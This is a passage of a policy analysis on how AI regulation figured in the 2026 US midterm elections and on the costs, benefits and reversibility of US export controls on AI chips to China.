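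Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in November. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Wiener was already a prominent state senator, and San Francisco would almost certainly have elected a Democrat whoever ran. His victory puts an experienced author of AI laws in Congress but is weak evidence of how the issue affects swing voters. Manny Rutinel's win in a closely divided Colorado district is better evidence. He made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, although the national swing to the Democrats surely helped too.

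Wiener, Rutinel and Bores also differed from Flynn in having served in a state legislature, so voters could judge them on their records as well as their donors. Flynn's supporters had wished for this after the Oregon race.

### Partisan or only prominent?

Early evidence suggests the parties were moving closer together. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and again in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*).

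| Officials who thought government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Gap | 32 points | 16 points |

In the survey, officials from the two parties had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits but disagreed more about policy. However, the survey did not cover state or federal politicians, and it predates the fights over SB 1047 and the super PACs.

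For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for governing AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their position on the left–right scale affected neither their support for regulation nor their choice of design.

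This is encouraging, but the proposals carried no party labels. Research cited by Hatz and colleagues suggests that on issues that already divide the parties, people often adopt the position of politicians they trust. Testing for that danger with AI would require showing people the same bill with either a Democratic or a Republican sponsor. The results show that Americans had no strong ideological reason to split over AI in late 2025, but without such a test we can't tell whether they would split if party leaders asked them to.

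AI was a prominent issue by the 2026 election. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure probably overstates the importance of AI safety, because a voter angry about an electricity bill could give the same answer and people can call many issues major. When the pollster David Shor compared 39 issues that autumn, AI came 22nd, about level with crime, according to Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. Shor also found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI, even after reading about the risk from China.

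Politicians have moved further apart on AI than voters have. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe Democrats across the country campaigning against technology billionaires and data centres. Some now see their majority as a mandate to investigate the industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats in important races. The Trump administration treats warnings about AI as an ideological enemy, but there are exceptions on the right. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Steve Bannon lobbied at Trump's club against overriding state AI laws. Donalds sided with the states as governor-elect.

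AI regulation has therefore become a prominent issue. Voters have not yet settled into party positions on it, though national politicians are starting to make it partisan. Super PACs and fellowships probably explain only a small part of its prominence. Electricity prices, fear of job losses and the Hugging Face break-in would have brought AI into the election without them. But the money made it easier to portray one side as acting for Anthropic or effective altruism and the other as acting for OpenAI's president and his fellow investors.

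### Making the cause look less like a faction

Backing both parties is the most obvious fix. Public First has a Republican and a Democratic super PAC under a nonpartisan one, and its candidates included Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has proposed a bill on AI and nuclear risks. But several of its Republicans lost while its Democrats did better, so its allies in the new Congress may come mostly from one party even though its spending was meant to be balanced. Donors must also help elect people they disagree with on almost everything except AI. Horizon's record suggests that working with both parties may not reassure critics either. Its fellows worked for more Republicans than Democrats, and critics treated this as evidence of infiltration.

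Disclosing funders would answer the charge of secrecy. Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network, does not have to name its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of what it passed to super PACs came from anonymous donors. Its only publicly known donor at that time was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, so the money for super PACs must have come from others. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that pays for the group's other work frees other donors' money for campaigns.

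Anonymity looks especially bad for a group whose first policy aim is to make AI companies more transparent. But disclosure gives critics material, and some donors would give less if their names were public. The Stanford Review built part of its case from public records of who had given to Jobs and Democracy. Still, a secret donor whose name later leaks would give critics a scandal. The bigger lesson from FTX is that disclosure is not enough, because it was widely known who had paid for Flynn's advertisements. A campaign also needs more than one large donor, so that one person's disgrace can't define it.

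Separating research from campaigning protects people whose advice depends on trust. A fellowship or think tank can refuse to endorse candidates, keep its staff out of campaigns and take money from people with different politics. Individuals face a similar choice, and Stein-Perlman (2025), in *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, shares a warning that people who might work in a Republican administration should think carefully before giving to Democrats. Small gifts are the worst option because they mark the donor as a partisan and have very little effect. Separation won't convince a determined opponent when the same few philanthropists fund both research and campaigning, but it can reassure a Republican senator who has to defend their choice of technical adviser. The main drawback is that the researchers who know most about a bill can't help its sponsor win an election.

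Staying out of elections would remove the problem, but it would not have kept AI out of the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future started first and had more than $100 million. Fairshake's success had already made members of both parties nervous, according to Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours tougher rules. If nobody had defended Bores, other legislators might have concluded that sponsoring an AI safety law would bring millions of dollars in attacks and no help. That could have deterred them from introducing such bills at all. Some early donors have come round to this view. In jefftk's *Coming Around To Political Donations* (2026), a Flynn donor argues for giving to campaigns again.

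One counterargument is that voters might have protected those legislators anyway. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress now fear angry voters more than pro-AI money. But that was less clear in late 2025, when the networks had to plan because they couldn't build a super PAC in the last month of a campaign.

Partisanship also hurts supporters of regulation more than its opponents. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a law on AI will normally need support from both parties, while 41 senators can block it. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, the industry could avoid a federal law even after losing most of the public argument. Advocates who enter elections therefore have more reason than their rivals to avoid contests between the parties. Defending a bill's sponsor in a primary, in either party, carries less of this risk than attacking a Republican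 in a close general election. Primary spending can still make enemies within the party, as Flynn's supporters did in Oregon when they spent millions against candidates local Democrats knew and liked.

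## Export controls on AI chips

The US government limits sales to China of the chips used to train and run the most capable AI models. It introduced the main limits in October 2022 through an executive rule, without a vote in Congress, and has revised them repeatedly since. People who care about the long-run future disagree about whether the controls have made it safer, partly because they make different guesses about when very capable AI will arrive and what governments will do then.

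### Who argued for the controls

The strongest support came from the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for security and foreign policy. In a history of President Biden's China policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that NSC officials expected advanced AI to give large military and economic advantages to the country that developed it first. They also thought AI's abilities would grow so quickly with computing power that a small early restriction would matter a great deal later. The Pentagon worried that China's armed forces were catching up. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, says they are meant to limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage".

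The Treasury Department was the most vocal opponent of the controls inside the government. Its officials expected China to catch up regardless, and thought the United States would have more leverage in talks about AI if Chinese companies still depended on American technology. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, also lobbied hard against them. Biden sided with the NSC because he thought it common sense not to sell China technology that could endanger American lives. The NSC had a plan ready by late 2021, but the dispute delayed it for most of a year. China's angry response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan then gave officials an opportunity to go ahead.

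Philanthropy contributed to the controls through CSET, a think tank that Open Philanthropy helped create. CSET had been working on proposals for chip controls since the first Trump administration. Its former director, Jason Matheny, took a senior White House job in technology policy, and Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, ran the NSC's technology team. CSET's research supported the claim that China would find it very hard to build its own chipmaking equipment.

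By funding CSET, Open Philanthropy, which was concerned about advanced AI, had helped pay for some of the people and evidence behind the controls. That doesn't make the controls a longtermist policy, since officials were mainly concerned with military and economic rivalry, and a person can work at CSET without being a longtermist. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress, had reached similar conclusions about China's weakness in chipmaking. Without CSET, the government would probably still have restricted some chips, though perhaps later or with less attention to chipmaking equipment. It is unclear how much Open Philanthropy considered the effect on relations with China when it funded CSET.

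### From chips to rented computing power

The October 2022 rule restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls it the most expansive export control action in decades. The rule also changed the aim of American policy from staying a couple of generations ahead to having as large a lead as possible. Officials wanted the larger lead because many older chips could soon do the work of fewer new ones.

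Nvidia quickly designed chips that technically complied with the rule. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the rule limited how fast a chip could exchange data with others to 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia offered China one chip that exchanged data at 400 and another at 300. In October 2023 the government restricted these chips too, by replacing the speed limit with measures of a chip's total processing power and how densely the chip packs it. The new measures also covered some powerful gaming chips. In December 2024 the government also restricted the fast memory that AI chips need.

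In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set quotas for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Quartz (2026), this left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia still needed licences. BIS confirmed only a year later that they did.

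Meanwhile the government loosened some limits on direct sales. In mid-2025 it let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a less powerful chip. In January 2026 it became more willing to license the stronger H200. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that an exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, so China would receive at most a third of the combined total.

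The latest rule deals with companies that rent chips instead of buying them. From 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides companies based in China and certain other countries with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already exceed this threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies.

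The rule may be open to a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to say its rules did not cover renting out computing power, and that it had supported a bill to extend its authority, which Congress has not passed. BIS announced that the Treasury and the NSC had directed the new rule. The Treasury had resisted the first controls but, under a different president, was now demanding stricter ones.

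### How far behind China is

Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. The comparison roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American.

The engineer Sebastian Raschka looks up when a closed model first matched the best open one. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains that he uses a fixed version of one index, so later changes to the test can't affect the result. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks both general ability and cyberattack skill. The British government's AI Security Institute also tests cyber skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, which campaigns for open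 models, used METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

| What the estimate measures | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, fixed index, December 2026 | 93 days | HeadTopics |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
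| Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Cyber skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows suggest that some open models do better on tests their developers could prepare for, although the private tests may also measure different skills. The size of the gap also depends on the index used. In September the best open model was 3 points behind on Artificial Analysis' index, but by late November Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The gap grew partly because American models improved and partly because Artificial Analysis added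 tests on which Chinese models did worse.

These measures cover only models that companies have released, so they can't show how far ahead anyone's private models are. They are also a poor guide to how many copies of a model a country can run. *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions two days after it launched Kimi K3 in July because it didn't have enough computing power. No measure of the gap shows how large it would have been without the controls.

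A model that lags by several months can still do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

### Whether the controls buy time

The main AI safety argument for the controls is that, with a large American lead, a company or the government could stop to fix a serious problem without letting China take the lead.

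The best evidence that restrictions slow Chinese developers comes from the developers themselves. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose each new model is three months behind the American frontier at release, and the frontier then advances steadily. Moonshot's lag would range from three to nine months and average six with a release every six months, but would average nine with a release every year. The longer wait would therefore add about three months to the average lag, or less if smaller updates came out in between.

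This forecast comes from an anonymous source and describes a complete loss of access, which may not happen. Moonshot is already trying to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Its rival Z.AI has also delayed a flagship model, but one source attributed part of that delay to better American safeguards against copying.

For years, smuggling and overseas rental made the controls weaker than they looked. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* estimated that $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China in about three months of 2025. US authorities suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. Renting may have mattered more. In January 2025, guests on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said that in a few years Malaysia had added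 about as much data-centre capacity, much of it for Chinese companies, as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. If China could rent so much computing power, its success before November 2026 doesn't prove that stricter controls would fail.

Some critics reject the idea of a decisive lead. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that AI has no finish line that would give the winner supreme power, only gradual gains that require more and more energy. If that is right, a few months' lead has little value. The argument seems weaker now that METR has found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because an early lead could grow if each model helps build the next.

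### What the controls provoke

The Treasury had warned that China would respond by building its own chips. Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*. The newsletter treats this as proof that the controls created China's industry. But revenue doesn't show how many chips Huawei makes or how good they are, and China was trying to replace foreign technology before 2022. Huawei's sales could also be growing because demand for AI is rising everywhere.

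Chinese chipmakers still have high costs and produce many faulty chips, although the government is funding several ways to work around the missing equipment. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says 2027 will be critical in showing whether systems built with Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen at first, but thinks switching to Chinese chips could eventually make China less vulnerable to American restrictions.

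Shortages have also encouraged Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites a Google DeepMind employee who thinks Moonshot built its own efficient training software because it had too few chips. Such methods can spread to other developers and remain useful even if the controls end.

Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Z.AI and Alibaba. Moonshot says the gains in Kimi K3 came from changes to the model's design. The AI researcher Michiel Bakker thought distillation alone could not explain the results. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation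 was clearly part of the explanation but nowhere near all of it.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model learned from them, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in making the copying look serious. The evidence that the controls caused the copying is also weak. A company short of chips has more reason to copy, but a company with plenty of chips would still save money by copying. Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot would distil American models even if it helped only a little.

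An overlooked effect of the controls is that they may encourage Chinese companies to publish their models. A company without enough chips to serve its customers can let others run its model instead. Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, thinks this partly explains why China allows such powerful models to become public, though he attributes three-quarters of the explanation to officials' failure to see the danger. If he is right, the controls have helped to spread capable models that nobody can recall or monitor. For someone who mainly fears misuse by small groups, this could outweigh the benefit of delaying AI development in China by several months.

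The controls also worsened relations between the US and China. The Carnegie Endowment lists them, along with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, as the three disputes behind the diplomatic crisis of autumn 2022. An open US attempt to gain the largest possible lead gives China a reason to hurry, but a shortage of chips limits how fast it can go. It is hard to separate the controls' contribution to the race from the effect of ChatGPT, which came out less than two months after the first rule.

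### Three assumptions that change the verdict

A calculation with invented numbers shows why people who accept the same facts can disagree about the policy. Suppose the controls do 60 units of good if very capable AI arrives while China is still short of chips and Americans use their lead to be careful. If it arrives later, when China has its own chips and the United States has lost its leverage, the controls do 20 units of harm. If they prevent a serious AI safety agreement between the two countries, that does 40 units of harm.

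Let s be the probability that very capable AI arrives while China is short of chips, c the probability that Americans then use the lead for caution, and k the probability that the controls prevent an agreement. The expected value of the controls is

60sc − 20(1 − s) − 40k.

| View | s | c | k | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | +16 |
| Expects AI later | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −9 |
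| Expects little caution | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −3 |
| Thinks an agreement was likely | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −4 |

Each critic agrees with the supporter about two of the three assumptions. If the supporter's other estimates stay the same, the controls do more harm than good if s falls below 0.48, c falls below about 0.17 or k rises above 0.5. This is a case of deep uncertainty, since the evidence doesn't rule out any of these views.

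Evidence on timing has strengthened the case for the controls. METR's findings and short-term warnings from people such as Paul Christiano make it more likely that very capable AI will arrive before China has enough chips of its own. Someone who expected such AI to take 20 years had good reason to oppose the controls in 2022, since China would have had ample time to adapt. Starting the controls later would have given Chinese chipmakers less warning, but it would also have let Chinese companies buy more chips first.

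It is much less certain that the controls will lead to more caution. An American company can't easily use a lead over China to slow down when its nearest competitor is another American company only a few months behind. A law that applied to every American company would help, but Lifland estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait Dario Amodei proposed would use up about two months of the lead. That is about two-thirds of Raschka's 93-day gap, so a wider gap would make the law easier to defend. But the officials who designed the controls wanted America's advantage to compound, and the controls don't require anyone to use it for safety.

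The evidence is mixed on whether the controls have hurt cooperation. Biden and Xi Jinping met five weeks after the first controls, and in November 2024 they agreed that AI must never control decisions to launch nuclear weapons, so the controls didn't prevent a narrow agreement. Chinese officials resisted many of the Pentagon's proposals for reducing the risk of a crisis, arguing that better communication would encourage the United States to act more aggressively. This suggests that a broad agreement on AI would have been difficult even without the controls, though not necessarily impossible. So far, no public agreement has exchanged access to chips for limits on dangerous AI.

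The calculation assumes that an American lead is good whenever Americans are cautious. Someone who fears that a government or company would use such a lead to seize power would value it less, as might many people outside the United States.

### A smaller yard

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as "a small yard and high fence", meaning strict limits on a few important technologies and open trade in everything else. ITIF (2025), a think tank that studies technology policy, argues that cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market would do more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. In a later report, ITIF (2025) criticizes the Biden administration for repeatedly expanding the set of restricted technologies, and recommends going back to restricting only a few of the most advanced ones.

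Narrower controls would leave American companies with more revenue, give China less reason to replace them as suppliers, and be easier to explain as a safety measure. But a developer can combine many weaker chips, which is why the United States abandoned its earlier policy of staying a couple of generations ahead. A limit on the total computing power available to one customer addresses this problem better than a limit on each chip. The November rule sets such a limit on rented chips and exempts systems that only recommend products or content. An online shop can therefore rent what it needs, but somebody has to check that it isn't training something else.

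Klumpp and Hensing (2024), in *“As Large of a Lead as Possible”?*, conclude that the Biden administration's wider technology measures extended the American lead, though at an extremely high cost. They still consider the strategy reasonable for American security. Narrowing the controls would lower that cost but also give up some of the lead.

### Review dates and diplomacy

Biden's officials planned to update the controls every year, but the updates mostly dealt with new chips and ways of evading the rules. In a review designed as a patch, officials would also ask whether the policy was still doing more good than harm. They could examine Chinese chip production, the gap between American and Chinese models, and any safety work that the American lead had made possible, and they would need to be free to recommend looser controls as well as tighter ones. The Asia Society proposes regular updates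 to the thresholds and a permanent group of technical advisers. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force and has no expiry date. However, chipmakers can prepare a lobbying campaign for a fixed review date, and Chinese buyers can wait for looser rules or stockpile chips before stricter ones.

Diplomacy can continue alongside the controls. The 2022 meeting between Biden and Xi led to regular private talks between Sullivan and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, which helped to steady relations in the following years. The United States could also use talks to explain what would lead it to relax the controls. Without this, China has no reason to offer anything in return.

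Diplomacy can weaken enforcement, however. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on exports to Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. But the government released the November rule on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi, so diplomacy and export controls don't always conflict.

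### Checking where chips are

Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips so that it can tell when somebody has diverted them. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, unless somebody has copied the secret code inside it.

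This would make smuggling easier to detect and could let the government approve more sales to countries such as Malaysia. It would not have stopped the rental trade, because a chip that Moonshot rents in Malaysia is where its owner said it would be. To find out who is using the chip, the government needs information about the data centre's customers.

Under the November rule, exporters already have to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. A system that also recorded what those customers were running would collect more sensitive information than a chip's location, and could expose trade secrets or let an American agency watch researchers and journalists abroad. Foreign buyers might also suspect that a chip able to report its location could do other things, such as shut down on command, and buy from a Chinese supplier instead.

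A narrower design would reduce these downsides. The chip could confirm only its country or region, and an independent body could hold the records and report only chips that had moved or stopped responding. Outside experts could inspect the code. The checks should apply to large data centres and exclude the gaming chips that became subject to the controls in 2023; otherwise the government would be tracking private individuals' computers. These limits would make small-scale smuggling harder to catch. The same technology could later help two governments verify an agreement, but China is unlikely to trust a system that only the United States controls.

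### How reversible the controls are

In principle, the controls are easy to undo. The government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it and reversed its restriction on the H20 within months.

The effects of export controls last longer than the controls themselves. DeepSeek is adapting its software from Nvidia's system to Huawei's, and it may not switch back if Washington lifts the restrictions, since Washington could reimpose them. Each reversal gives Chinese companies another reason to rely on domestic suppliers. The controls have also created American interests that would resist changing them. Tarun Chhabra, who helped design the controls, now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Anthropic benefits commercially when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips.

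Relaxing the controls can be just as hard to reverse. Once Nvidia has delivered chips to China, the United States can't take them back, and they will remain useful for years. A data centre outside China, however, can cut off a customer who rents its chips. Renting therefore left the United States more options than selling, and it kept Chinese developers dependent on American technology, as the Treasury had wanted in 2022. But a customer can copy a finished model before losing access, so the United States would have to cut off access before training finished.
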